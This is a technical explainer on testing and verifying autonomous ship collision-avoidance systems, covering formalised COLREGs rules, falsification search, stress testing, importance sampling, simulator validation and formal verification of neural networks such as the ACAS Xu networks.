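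| R5 | Overtaking | Turn at least 20° to either side in time |
| R6 | Standing on | Turn less than 10° until the situation ends |

To choose among R3 to R6, the program divides the sea around the vessel into four sectors. The front sector extends 5 degrees to each side of the bow, the rear sector begins 112.5 degrees from the bow on each side, and the left and right sectors lie between them. The program then compares the vessels' headings. In a crossing encounter, for example, the other vessel is in the right sector and heading towards the left.

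It also uses the velocity obstacle method to check whether the vessels are on a collision course. The program draws a circle around each vessel, then shrinks its own vessel to a point and enlarges the other circle to compensate. Lines from the point to the edges of the enlarged circle form a cone. If the vessel's velocity relative to the other lies inside the cone, the two will collide unless one changes course or speed. An encounter exists if a collision could happen within 420 seconds.

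Some of the translations omit much of what the original rules require. R2 reduces "safe speed" to not reversing and not exceeding a typical engine limit, which almost any ship in open water satisfies. R6 checks only the course, although Rule 17 also requires the stand-on vessel to hold its speed. A ship that stopped would therefore pass R6.

Krasowski and Althoff tested the rules on AIS records of 1,298 vessels in three areas off the US coast in January 2019. About 98 percent of the vessels obeyed all six. AIS leaves out boats without a transmitter, and the researchers had to interpolate between position reports, but the larger problem is vacuous satisfaction, in which a vessel counts as obeying a rule that never applied to it. When the same researchers later searched that month's traffic for critical encounters, in which two ships on crossing paths came within 5,000 metres of each other,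 they found only 49, involving at most 98 vessels. If all of the roughly 26 vessels that broke a rule were among them, about a quarter of the ships in critical encounters broke a rule. This estimate is rough because the two searches used different criteria, but it suggests that the 98 percent figure is weak evidence about how crews behave when the rules apply.

That later search comes from *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024), which also revised the rules. A new rule, R1, covers emergencies. The program works out everywhere the other vessel could be during the next 180 seconds, given limits on its speed and acceleration. If the stand-on vessel would enter that area by holding its course, it must make a last-minute manoeuvre. R1 outranks the other rules, and R6 ranks lowest.

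In simulation, a learned planner that could choose only moves allowed by the revised formulas had no collisions in 600 constructed test scenarios, whereas planners that were only rewarded for following the COLREGs collided in 2.85 percent. The other vessel in these scenarios kept a nearly constant course and speed, so the result doesn't show how well the formulas work when the other skipper turns the wrong way.

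Specialists also disagree about whether the formulas match the law. Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, argued that the 2024 ranking may breach Rule 13(d). Krasowski and Althoff ranked R6 last on the grounds that a stand-on vessel can become the give-way vessel when the other vessel changes course. But under Rule 13(d), an overtaking vessel must keep clear of the vessel it is overtaking until it is past, however the bearing between them changes.

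### Who should choose the numbers?

Pedersen and colleagues work at DNV, a Norwegian classification society, which certifies ships against technical standards. They say "safe speed", "ample time", "readily apparent" and "safe distance" have no measurable definition, and propose that testers supply one. Their example limits for a stand-on vessel depend on the time left until the closest approach. The vessel must hold its course until seven minutes remain, may manoeuvre after that, and must manoeuvre once five minutes remain. The other ship should never come within two minutes. They set a lower "safe speed" in poor visibility, in heavy traffic and near shore.

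The case for agreeing on such limits is that a developer has to put some number in the program anyway, and without an agreed one, each developer will choose privately. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* reports that regulators need clear, measurable thresholds before they can certify such systems. It also describes fuzzy logic, in which a passing distance can be safe to a degree between 0 and 1. This avoids a sudden jump from "unsafe" to "safe", but someone still has to choose the curve that relates distance to safety and the degree of safety that counts as a pass.

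In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS*, Porathe (2019) opposed putting numbers in the regulations themselves. He argued that the text would become very long and still miss cases, and that general wording lets courts adapt the rules as ships and training change. In a law thesis, Movaghar (2023) also concluded that the COLREGs should stay qualitative, with some amendments.

A small difference in a threshold can change what a vessel must do. The COLREGs give no angle for "head-on", so researchers choose one, usually 5 or 10 degrees. Krasowski and Althoff used 5, while *Staying on Spec* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) used 10. If the example vessel meets a faster ship six degrees to port of its bow, on a nearly opposite course, it must hold its course under the 5-degree threshold but turn to starboard under the 10-degree one.

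Even judges have disagreed about when two vessels are "crossing". In *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited v Nautical Challenge Ltd* (2021), the UK Supreme Court considered a 2015 collision between a container ship and a large oil tanker. According to Quadrant Chambers, a group of barristers, two lower courts had held that the crossing rules apply only if the vessel that would have to give way is on a steady course. The Supreme Court found no such requirement. Legally, there is a risk of collision if the vessels approach each other on a steady bearing.

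This ruling also exposes a weakness in the 2021 formula, which requires a collision course at every recorded step for about a minute. At 4,500 metres, the cone for two 175-metre ships is less than five degrees wide. A give-way vessel that wanders slightly could leave the cone repeatedly, restarting the one-minute count each time, even though its bearing hardly changes.

Thresholds also affect how developers design. A planner that turns exactly 20 degrees after 119 seconds passes the crossing formula, but few officers would call that turn early or substantial. Robustness values help because a tester can require the planner to pass by a comfortable margin.

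The two positions can coexist, because agreed thresholds can serve as a test standard for one operational design domain while courts keep the general wording. Porathe wanted the algorithms to be precise even though the law is not, and suggested taking the limits for each area from local AIS data. But AIS data show what crews do, which may differ from what they should do. Porathe described a fast ferry whose officers kept clear of everything that moved, whatever the COLREGs required. Experienced navigators would have to review any limits taken from such data.

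Good seamanship is even harder to write down. Rule 2(a) holds crews responsible for neglecting any precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen", and no list of those precautions exists. A tester can write a formula for a particular precaution, such as slowing down near a group of kayaks, only after someone has thought of it.

### Several ships, and permission to break the rules

The COLREGs assign duties between pairs of vessels, and these duties can conflict. A ship being overtaken must hold its course, but it must also turn if a third ship approaches from starboard. Rule 2(b) allows departures from the rules to avoid immediate danger, but does not specify a distance or time at which a departure becomes acceptable.

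Pedersen and colleagues simulated a similar conflict. Their ship had to turn to starboard for a vessel it met head-on, but hold its course for another approaching from port. Neither of the other vessels manoeuvred. When the ship turned to starboard straight away, it passed the first vessel safely but came too close to the second, and scored −1.0 on Rule 17, the lowest possible value. When it made a complete circle before turning to starboard, every score was above zero, including +1.0 on Rule 17.

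A ship that turned through 360 degrees thus received full marks on the rule about holding course. The formula allows a manoeuvre once the other vessel is within seven minutes, so the score is not necessarily wrong. But two other scores were only 0.01, and the paper acknowledges that the results depend on the size and shape of the zones drawn around each ship. A navigator on either of the other vessels might also have been confused by the circle. Porathe thought it essential that people on other ships can predict what an autonomous vessel will do, and none of these scores measures that.

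Lercher and colleagues represent the conflict explicitly by ranking avoiding collisions above all other duties, but not ranking giving way and standing on against each other, because the COLREGs don't either. One manoeuvre counts as at least as good as another if, for every duty on which it does worse, it does better on a more important one. Two manoeuvres that each break a different one of the unranked duties are therefore both acceptable, provided neither makes a collision worse.

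This lets a program check whether a violation was excusable, which is close to the judgement a court must make under Rule 2(b). In seven simulated encounters with up to four vessels, the program could classify every violation in the chosen solutions as either forced by a conflicting duty or unavoidable with the available manoeuvres.

The method still has large practical limits. Each vessel chose from a finite list of paths, so a violation the program classes as unavoidable might be avoidable with a path that is not on the list. The largest encounter had 164,934 combinations of paths, and the number grows exponentially with the number of vessels. The vessels also agree on a solution by exchanging messages, which a fishing boat with a human skipper would not do.

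### Requirements for what the vessel sees

All these formulas take the vessels' positions, courses and speeds as given. On the example vessel, the detector and tracker have to supply these values, and the verdict can depend on which source's values the program uses.

The two fast craft approach head-on at a combined 41 metres per second. If the program uses their true positions, the encounter begins 420 seconds before impact, when they are about 17 kilometres apart, and each must turn within the next two minutes. A vessel that detects boats only at two kilometres can't comply. If the program instead uses the vessel's own tracks, the encounter begins at detection, with 49 seconds left. It never lasts the 60 seconds the formula requires, so the vessel satisfies the head-on rule vacuously even if it collides.

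Engineers therefore need a separate requirement for perception. One might be that whenever a craft longer than five metres is within two kilometres, the tracker reports a position within 50 metres of it within five seconds. This can be written as an ordinary temporal-logic formula, but to evaluate it, the program needs the true position of every craft. A simulator can supply these positions. At sea, testers can put satellite receivers on boats they hire, but not on every passing craft. Since nobody can define a boat as a condition on pixels, engineers rely on substitutes.

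The most common substitute is labelled data. The network must agree with human labels on, say, 99 percent of the craft in a set of test pictures. The labellers therefore decide what counts as a boat. In a picture 1,920 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, a five-metre boat seen side-on at two kilometres is about five pixels across, and two careful labellers may disagree about whether it is a boat or a wave. The percentage also doesn't show whether misses occur in long runs, such as those that glare causes. A proof that small changes to a picture won't change the network's answer doesn't show that the answer is correct.

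Engineers can also set limits on the detector's errors, such as a minimum detection range and a maximum error in bearing. The planner in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* uses such limits. It enlarges the other vessel by the greatest possible position error, which widens the collision cone. If the two vessels' circles have a combined radius of 100 metres and the vessels are one kilometre apart, the cone extends 5.7 degrees to each side. A possible error of 50 metres increases this to 8.6 degrees. The planner widens the cone further to allow for errors in the other vessel's velocity.

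Dietrich and colleagues include the uncertainty in the robustness value, which becomes a range. If a boat's closest approach is 550 metres, give or take 100, the robustness value for the 500-metre rule is between −50 and +150 metres, and the monitor cannot determine whether the vessel will comply. A range shows the uncertainty better than a single number, but its reliability depends on where the error limits come from. The researchers measured disturbances on model vessels up to 2.6 metres long and treated all values between the observed extremes as equally likely. The calculation would not cover a wave larger than any in the data. Error limits also apply only to craft that the vessel has detected, so the planner draws no cone for a boat that the detector misses.

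A third substitute is to require the sensors to agree, for example that a camera detection on the same bearing soon follows any radar contact within two kilometres. The program can check this at sea without knowing the true positions. Porathe suggested comparing radar and camera images to decide whether visibility is restricted. When it is, Rule 19 replaces the crossing rule and makes both vessels responsible for keeping clear. But a mismatch doesn't reveal which sensor is wrong. A radar echo with no matching picture could be a ship in a fog bank or a reflection from a wave. The sensors can also agree and both be wrong, since both may miss a plastic kayak low in the water.

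## How does automated search find failures in simulation?

Once a requirement is a formula, a computer can look for runs that violate it. Engineers call this search falsification. Suppose the example vessel must always stay at least 500 metres from other craft, and a tester wants to know whether a boat crossing from starboard can make it break that rule. The search program repeats these steps:

1. Choose the scenario's parameters, such as the boat's bearing, course and speed.
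2. Simulate the encounter, with the vessel's own software in control.
3. Compute the robustness value, which here is the closest approach minus 500 metres.
4. Use the values so far to choose the next scenario.
5. Stop when a value is negative or the budget of runs is gone.

If a boat at 12 knots gives +400 metres and a boat at 16 knots gives +150, a faster boat is the obvious next choice. At 19 knots the value might be −20, and the search ends.

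The result is a counterexample, a specific run that engineers can replay and examine. One counterexample is enough to show that the simulated vessel does not always meet the requirement. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish falsification from two harder tasks: finding the most likely violation and estimating how probable violations are overall. To falsify a requirement, a tester only needs to know which events could happen at sea, but the harder tasks also require a probability for each event.

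### Choosing the next scenario

The simplest method skips the fourth step and picks every scenario at random. If one scenario in 10,000 leads to a violation, 30,000 random runs have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one violation, by the same arithmetic as the 3/p rule for sea trials. Random sampling requires no assumptions about how the vessel behaves, and the number of runs needed does not depend on how many parameters a scenario has. This makes it a good baseline for more complicated methods.

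Developers can also test a planner on a fixed set of scenarios. Researchers on ship collision avoidance often use the Imazu set, which has 22 encounters with up to three other ships and a high risk of collision. A shared set makes it easy to compare planners. However, a developer who adjusts a planner until it passes all 22 will still know little about how it handles a slightly different encounter.

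Researchers at Texas A&M University and the American Bureau of Shipping, a classification society, used Imazu encounters in two companion studies in March 2026. The first, *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026), placed one encounter in a model of the Port of Los Angeles. One ship crossed the autonomous vessel's path while another approached head-on. All three were 175-metre container ships that started at 10 metres per second. The researchers tested a medium-power radar in three levels of rain, fog and waves, then a stronger and a weaker radar in the worst weather.

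| Weather | Radar | Closest approach to crossing ship | Closest approach to head-on ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Medium | 606 m | 701 m |
| Moderate | Medium | 607 m | 784 m |
| Severe | Medium | 610 m | 1,137 m |
| Severe | Strong | 606 m | 771 m |
| Severe | Weak | 605 m | 1,089 m |

There were no collisions, and with the medium radar the vessel kept farthest from the other ships in severe weather, but it behaved worse. Errors in the other ships' measured positions grew from about 0.1 metres to 60, and errors in their velocities grew from 0.02 metres per second to 15, which is more than the ships' actual speed. The collision warning switched on and off while the ships were still outside the collision zone, so the vessel turned too early and swung up to 55 degrees off its heading instead of 31.5. Patil and colleagues warned that such needless turns could be hazardous in heavy traffic.

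A search only for small passing distances would have moved away from severe weather and missed this problem. To find it, the tester would need another requirement, such as a limit on how often the warning may switch on and off.

The companion study, *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, tested a planner near shallow water in two encounters adapted from the Imazu set. The closest approaches were 552 and 597 metres. The planner made 10,000 decisions in each run, and the slowest took less than 6 milliseconds of the 100 available. This is useful evidence that the planner can meet its deadline, but two successful runs are too few to show how often it fails. Neither study searched for failures or compared its planner with another.

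Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to decide what to simulate next. It often relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar scenarios have similar robustness values. For each scenario x that nobody has run, the model gives an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near completed runs and large far from them. A cautious tester might look at

μ(x) − 2σ(x).

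After the runs at 12 and 16 knots, for example, the model might predict +275 metres at 14 knots with a standard deviation of 40, and +50 metres at 25 knots with a standard deviation of 200. Subtracting two standard deviations gives cautious values of +195 and −350, so the program simulates the 25-knot boat next.

Torben, Glomsrud and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, applied this approach to the collision-avoidance system of a small high-speed vessel. They wrote temporal-logic requirements for keeping a safe distance, completing the mission and obeying the COLREGs. Their program prioritised scenarios with low predicted robustness or high uncertainty. It stopped when it found a violation, or when the model predicted with enough confidence that the vessel would pass across the whole parameter range. They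 reported that the search finished in a feasible time and found violations that would have been hard to find manually or by brute force.

The second stopping condition lets the tester draw a conclusion from a search that finds no failures. That conclusion depends on similar scenarios having similar results, which is doubtful near a threshold. If the planner treats a boat 4.9 degrees off the bow as head-on and one at 5.1 degrees as crossing, it may turn for one and hold its course for the other. The robustness value then jumps between them, and a model based on runs at 3 and 7 degrees could miss a narrow band of failures. Testers can reduce this risk by adding runs on both sides of every threshold they know about, but a neural network may have thresholds that nobody knows about.

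### The most likely failure

A search that is free to choose anything will often find absurd failures, such as a boat that reverses direction at full speed just before impact. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. At each moment in the simulation, a program chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a turn by another craft. It usually learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward in three parts:

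- At each step, it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a bonus or no penalty.
- If the run ends safely, it loses points in proportion to how far the run was from failure.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the most likely run has the highest score. Suppose one collision requires a single event with a chance of one in 1,000, and another requires five independent events with a chance of one in ten each. Their scores are −6.9 and −11.5, so the program ranks the first collision higher, which is 100 times as likely. The penalty for safe runs lets the program learn from near misses before it has found any failure.

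*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), written by members of the ACAS X validation team, describes using the method to search simulated encounters for the most likely near mid-air collisions. ACAS X is an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing at the time. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

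The simulator's models of sensors, aircraft and pilots were complicated and would have been difficult to control directly, so the search controlled the seeds of the random-number generators instead. A seed is the number from which a generator computes its whole sequence, so the same seeds always reproduce the same run. The search could keep a promising series of seeds and vary the seeds that followed. The only information it needed was whether a near collision had occurred, how close the aircraft had come and how probable each step was.

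The team tested encounters involving two or three aircraft. They also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was meant to replace, by searching for encounters in which only one system failed. No system can prevent every collision, so a list of failures alone does not show whether ACAS X improves on TCAS. The team reported its results to the developers, who could still change the design.

The ranking of failures depends on the probabilities in the simulator. If the simulator gives a slow pilot response a probability of one in 1,000 when the real figure is one in 20, the search will underestimate the probability of collisions involving slow pilots by a factor of 50. The problem is likely to be worse at sea, where small boats often carry no transmitter and leave few records of how they move.

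### Testing software without seeing inside it

The software on a ship often comes from several companies, which may not want to share their code. Co-simulation lets testers connect different organisations' models of the hull, engine, autopilot and other parts. Each supplier can compile its model into a file that hides how it works, and the models exchange inputs and outputs at set times. *PyGemini* (Vasstein, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Simulation Platform, which supports this kind of testing. DNV developed the platform with the manufacturer Kongsberg, the research institute SINTEF and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

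Sitorus and colleagues used software from that platform to test a deliberately simple collision-avoidance system. When the system detects a threat, it sets the throttle to half and turns to starboard by a fixed angle. It can respond to only one ship at a time. A learning program controlled two other ships by giving each up to five new waypoints, with limits on how sharply each ship could turn. Because the program did not have access to the simulation's full internal state, the researchers gave it a memory of earlier observations.

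The researchers trained a program with a memory on 100 traffic cases, over 10 million decisions, or more than a million simulated voyages. It then caused a collision in 68 of the same 100 cases, compared with 58 and 54 for two learning algorithms without a memory. Its advantage over the better of these mostly disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. Over five training runs, it caused collisions in an average of 66.8 percent of cases, compared with 65.2 and 51.8 percent for the other two.

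The study did not compare these algorithms with random waypoints. The same number of voyages would have allowed more than 10,000 random attempts at each traffic case, which might also have found many collisions. The trained program has the advantage that testers can apply it to a new case without starting again, but the researchers measured its success only on the cases used for training.

The reward also differed from the one used for ACAS X. It discouraged abrupt changes of course but encouraged the other ships to steer towards an interception. Merchant crews rarely try to intercept another ship, so the collisions found this way are not necessarily the most likely ones in ordinary traffic. They may be more relevant to a naval vessel, which could face hostile boats that try to intercept it.

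When the researchers made the system under test turn to port instead of starboard, the number of cases with collisions fell from 68 to 19. The search program had learned to exploit a ship that turned to starboard, so the drop doesn't show that turning to port is safer. After another 10 million decisions of training with both versions, the program caused collisions in 55 cases. Testers who reuse an old search on new software could therefore conclude that the software is safer when the search is just poorly adapted to it. Each of the original training runs took about five days on 64 processor cores, so a company that updates its software weekly would barely finish one search before the next update.

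### Training on the failures

Developers can also use the failures to improve the vessel. Müller and colleagues trained a planner by reinforcement learning this way. During training, a search program repeatedly looked for encounters in which the current planner broke the COLREGs, using up to 320 simulations per search. The scenarios it generated replaced the oldest ones in a pool of 1,024 on which the planner trained. The other vessel had to follow the rules that applied to it, so the planner was responsible for any violation.

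The researchers tried three search methods, which gave similar results. Each starts with varied guesses and moves towards those with lower robustness values. For comparison, the researchers trained another planner on random scenarios. They trained each planner ten times and tested it on two sets of 10,000 scenarios, one random and one taken from the searches.

| Result | Trained on random scenarios | Trained on search results |
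|---|---|---|
| Random test: a rule applied | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| Random test: obeyed the rule when it applied | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Random test: broke a rule, out of all runs | 4.3% | 3.4–3.7% |
| Random test: reached the destination | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
| Search-based test: obeyed the rule when it applied | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |

The largest improvement was on the search-based test, but its scenarios came from the training of the planners that did well on it. The random test is stronger evidence because it favoured the planner trained on random scenarios, yet the other planners still obeyed the rules more often when the rules applied.

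The benefit was much smaller across all runs, with the share containing a violation falling only from 4.3 percent to about 3.5 percent, because the planners trained on search results entered more encounters in which a rule applied. They also reached their destination much less often, partly because they made larger evasive turns. A vessel that fails to arrive in more than half its runs would have little practical use, so developers need to test mission success alongside safety.

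After developers train the planner on the failures, they need new ones to test it against. A planner that passes the scenarios it trained on may only have learned those scenarios. Testing it on scenarios found by a different search method, preferably run by a separate team, would provide better evidence.

### From failures to a failure rate

A list of counterexamples does not show how often the vessel will fail, because a search can find seventy variations on one very rare event and only one example of a failure that happens every week. Importance sampling can use the search results to estimate the failure rate.

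Testers make the discovered failures more common, as in the car simulations described earlier, and correct for this afterwards. If they run N simulations, and scenario x has probability p(x) in real traffic and q(x) in the test, then

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that failed.

Suppose the example vessel fails whenever a crossing boat swings more than 20 degrees towards it, and that swings in real traffic follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5 degrees. About one encounter in 31,600 would then end in failure. Estimating this rate with a standard error of 10 percent of its value would take about 3.2 million random runs.

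Once a search has found the failure at 20 degrees, testers can centre the bell curve there, so that about half the runs fail. The correction for a swing of x degrees is

p(x)/q(x) = exp(8 − 0.8x).

A failure at 20 degrees therefore counts as 0.00034 of a failure, and one at 25 degrees as 0.000006. About 450 runs now give the same precision as 3.2 million random ones.

This saving depends on the search having found every important kind of failure. Suppose the vessel also fails when a boat swings more than 15 degrees away from it, which happens in one encounter in 740. The shifted bell curve almost never produces such a swing. The 450 runs would still give an estimated failure rate of about one in 31,600, with a small margin of error, but the true rate would be more than 40 times higher. About 2,200 runs from the original distribution would have a 95 percent chance of exposing the second problem.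 Testers should therefore reserve some runs for the original distribution, even after a successful search.

The estimate also requires realistic values of p(x). AIS records can supply them for many large ships, but the waypoints that Sitorus and colleagues' program chose have no measured probability in real traffic. We therefore can't infer how often the ship would collide in real encounters from the program causing collisions in 68 of 100 cases.

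### What an unsuccessful search shows

A search may find no failure because the vessel is safe or because the search was poor. In one of Sitorus and colleagues' traffic cases, the vessel was much faster than the other two ships. Two of the three learning algorithms found no collision, but the third found one by sending a ship well off its original course and then turning it sharply. A tester who had used only the first two might have concluded that the case was safe.

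In two other cases, none of the three algorithms found a collision. The researchers explained that the other ships were too slow, too far away or on unsuitable courses to reach the vessel. This explanation is better evidence of safety than the unsuccessful searches because it rules out collisions in scenarios that the algorithms did not try.

Without such an explanation, testers need a coverage claim, a statement of which scenarios their runs represent and how confident they are about the rest. *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* describes a prototype developed in cooperation with the Norwegian defence establishment. Its scenario generator is meant to search for poor performance and ultimately cover enough of the possible scenarios. Adequate coverage quickly becomes harder to achieve as the number of ships increases.

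Suppose each of the other craft has four parameters (distance, bearing, course and speed), and testers want to try every combination of ten values for each parameter.

| Other craft | Parameters | Runs needed | Time at one run per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 2 | 8 | 100 million | 3.2 years |
| 3 | 12 | 1 trillion | 32,000 years |

A thousand computers would reduce the last figure to 32 years, but a fourth craft would multiply it by 10,000. A Gaussian process needs far fewer runs than a complete grid because it estimates the values between those runs. But it also becomes less effective as parameters are added, because most scenarios are then far from any completed run.

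The table even assumes that the other craft never manoeuvre. In Sitorus and colleagues' experiment, two ships with five waypoints each, and two numbers per waypoint, had up to 20 parameters in addition to their starting conditions. Testers therefore have to limit their claims. They might cover every encounter with one boat on a steady course, within a stated range of speeds and bearings, and search everything else less completely.

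Extra ships also make failures harder to interpret. Müller and colleagues used only two vessels, because duties under the COLREGs can conflict when there are more. A search for rule violations would readily find such conflicts, but they wouldn't reveal a fault in the planner. Counting only collisions as failures avoids conflicts between rules, but two ships pursuing a slower vessel may still make a collision unavoidable. For each failure, testers should check whether any manoeuvre within the vessel's limits would have prevented it.

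### Checking the simulator

Automated search can also find failures that are caused by mistakes in the simulator. A program that looks for low robustness values does not distinguish between a weakness in the vessel and an error in the model of its rudder. The search tends to reach extreme conditions, where engineers have the least data for checking the model.

Engineers can check a reported failure by recreating it at sea with a hired boat and a larger safety distance. If the real vessel handles the encounter well, the simulator was probably wrong and the engineers have only lost some time. It is more dangerous when the simulator makes a difficult encounter look easy, because the search then misses it and engineers have no reason to test it at sea.

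To check the hull model, engineers can record turns and stops at sea, give the simulator the same rudder and throttle commands, and compare the paths. For radar, they can put satellite receivers on two vessels, record the echoes, and reproduce the positions and weather in the simulator. They should then compare the recorded and simulated range of first detection, position errors, false echoes and length of detection gaps.

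The important test of a camera simulation is whether the detector makes the same mistakes on real and simulated pictures of the same scene, because a neural network can give different results for two pictures that look alike to a person. If the simulator omits salt on the lens or glare from low sun, the detector will seem more reliable than it is, even if the simulated water looks realistic.

Vasstein and colleagues reported a lack of standards for validating simulator data. They compared eight software tools for maritime simulation and autonomy and found that six could simulate cameras, but only one could simulate radar. People usually build virtual boats and scenery by hand, so the models vary less than real boats and scenery do. It is unclear how this affects test results. If a simulator has 20 models of small boats, a million runs will still test a detector on only 20 small-boat designs.

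The radar model of Patil and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. It uses standard formulas for how rain and fog weaken an echo, then calculates the error in measured distance as

σ = c / (2B√(2·SNR)),

where c is the speed of light, B is the radar's bandwidth and SNR is the strength of the echo relative to the noise. For the medium-power radar, which has a bandwidth of 20 megahertz, an error of 60 metres corresponds to an echo with less than a hundredth of the noise's power. Even if the 60 metres represents three standard deviations, the echo is much weaker than the noise. A real radar would probably lose track of the ship. In the model as described, every ship within range and in direct line of sight still produces a measurement, only a less accurate one.

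The model therefore covers inaccurate detections much better than missed ones. Its noise formula also leaves out echoes from waves, which can hide a small boat in rough seas. Patil and colleagues reported no comparison with radar recordings made at sea. Their results show how the planner responds to the modeled errors, which may differ from those of a real radar in a storm.

Sitorus et al. and Müller et al. largely avoided these difficulties by giving the collision-avoidance software the other ships' positions and speeds directly. Their searches could find encounters that the software handled badly, but not boats that a camera detector would miss. Testers could combine the two kinds of evidence by adding gaps in detection to the simulation and searching for the shortest gap that causes a collision. If that gap were 20 seconds, they could use recordings from sea trials to measure how often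 the real detector loses a boat for that long.

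## What can be proved about a neural network, and how large a one?

Unlike a search, a proof covers every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried. To prove something about a neural network f, an engineer chooses a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. A program called a verifier then tries to show that

f(x) ∈ Y for every x in X.

If the statement is false, the verifier should find a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output lies outside Y.

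If the example vessel had a learned planner, X could contain every encounter with a boat one to two kilometres away on the starboard bow, and Y could contain every output that orders a turn to starboard. No formula defines a boat in a picture, so engineers who check the camera detector usually start with one photograph of a boat. X then contains every picture that differs slightly from that photograph, and Y contains every output that still reports the boat.

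*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. An unsound verifier could approve a dangerous network. An incomplete one will sometimes return "unknown" for a property that holds, which wastes time but does no other harm.

### Why the number of cases grows so fast

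Much of the research concerns networks made of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is active and outputs the sum; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Once the state of every unit is known, the network reduces to a linear formula, and ordinary software for linear inequalities can complete the verification quickly.

Some units stay in the same state for every input in X. The others are undecided, and N undecided units can have up to 2^N combinations of states. Ten undecided units give up to 1,024 combinations, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete by showing how to turn any logic puzzle of a type known to be hard into a question about a ReLU network. Every known complete method can therefore take exponential time on the worst networks, although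 many real ones are much easier.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input, two ReLU units and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

The requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. A person can see that y is the absolute value of x, so its maximum is 1. A verifier has to derive this from the network's units.

Interval arithmetic takes the least computation. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because the method doesn't account for both units receiving the same x, which prevents them from both outputting 1.

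A linear relaxation keeps track of x. For inputs between −1 and 1, the ReLU curve never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, so

ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

When the verifier adds these, x cancels and y ≤ 1, which proves the requirement.

Splitting the problem at x = 0 also works. If x is zero or more, the second unit outputs zero and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is zero or less, the first unit outputs zero and y = −x, which is also at most 1. So the maximum is exactly 1. Two undecided units could have produced four cases, but one split settled both. Even interval arithmetic gives the exact answer on each half.

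In a larger network, a verifier carries such bounds forward or backward through the layers, which is known as bound propagation. It is fast and sound, but each layer adds some slack, and after many layers the final bound may be useless. Branch and bound removes the slack by splitting only where necessary:

1. Compute a cheap bound for the whole of X.
2. If the bound meets the requirement, stop.
3. Otherwise, look for a counterexample.
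4. If none turns up, split X or one undecided unit in two, and repeat the steps on each half.

Whenever a quickly computed bound settles one piece, the verifier can skip every case inside it. α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), one of the leading tools, does this on graphics processors. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on an undecided unit, and the α part of the method adjusts these slopes to tighten the final bound. The β part adds the conditions from each split, such as "x is at least zero", to the bound calculation.

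### ACAS Xu, from ten days to seconds

The ACAS Xu lookup table for uncrewed aircraft needed more than two gigabytes of memory, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. In a prototype, developers replaced it with 45 neural networks that together took less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 weights. It takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

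Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues wanted to rule out errors between the tested points, so they wrote ten properties. One is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, directly ahead and on a collision course. Another is that the advice is a strong right turn if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

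The Reluplex program extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, corrects these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only after five corrections. Splitting about a tenth of the units often settled all the others, so the program always checked far fewer than 2^300 cases.

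Reluplex examined 171 combinations of a property and a network. It proved 130, found counterexamples to 36 and ran out of time on five. The completed runs took about 877,000 seconds in total, or ten days. In 35 of the 36 failures, a network gave "clear of conflict" the worst score although the other aircraft was distant and slow. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, because the networks are meant to favour their previous advice. These counterexamples exposed a poorly chosen requirement, which is a validation problem. In the remaining failure, the network's output did not match the lookup table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

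The same networks are now an easy test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 combinations of network and property, usually in a few seconds each, against a limit of 116 seconds. They also settled the cases that Reluplex had failed to settle. In one of these, α,β-CROWN took 0.4 seconds to find a counterexample to the property that a certain network never advises a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart vertically. Graphics processors account for part of the improvement.

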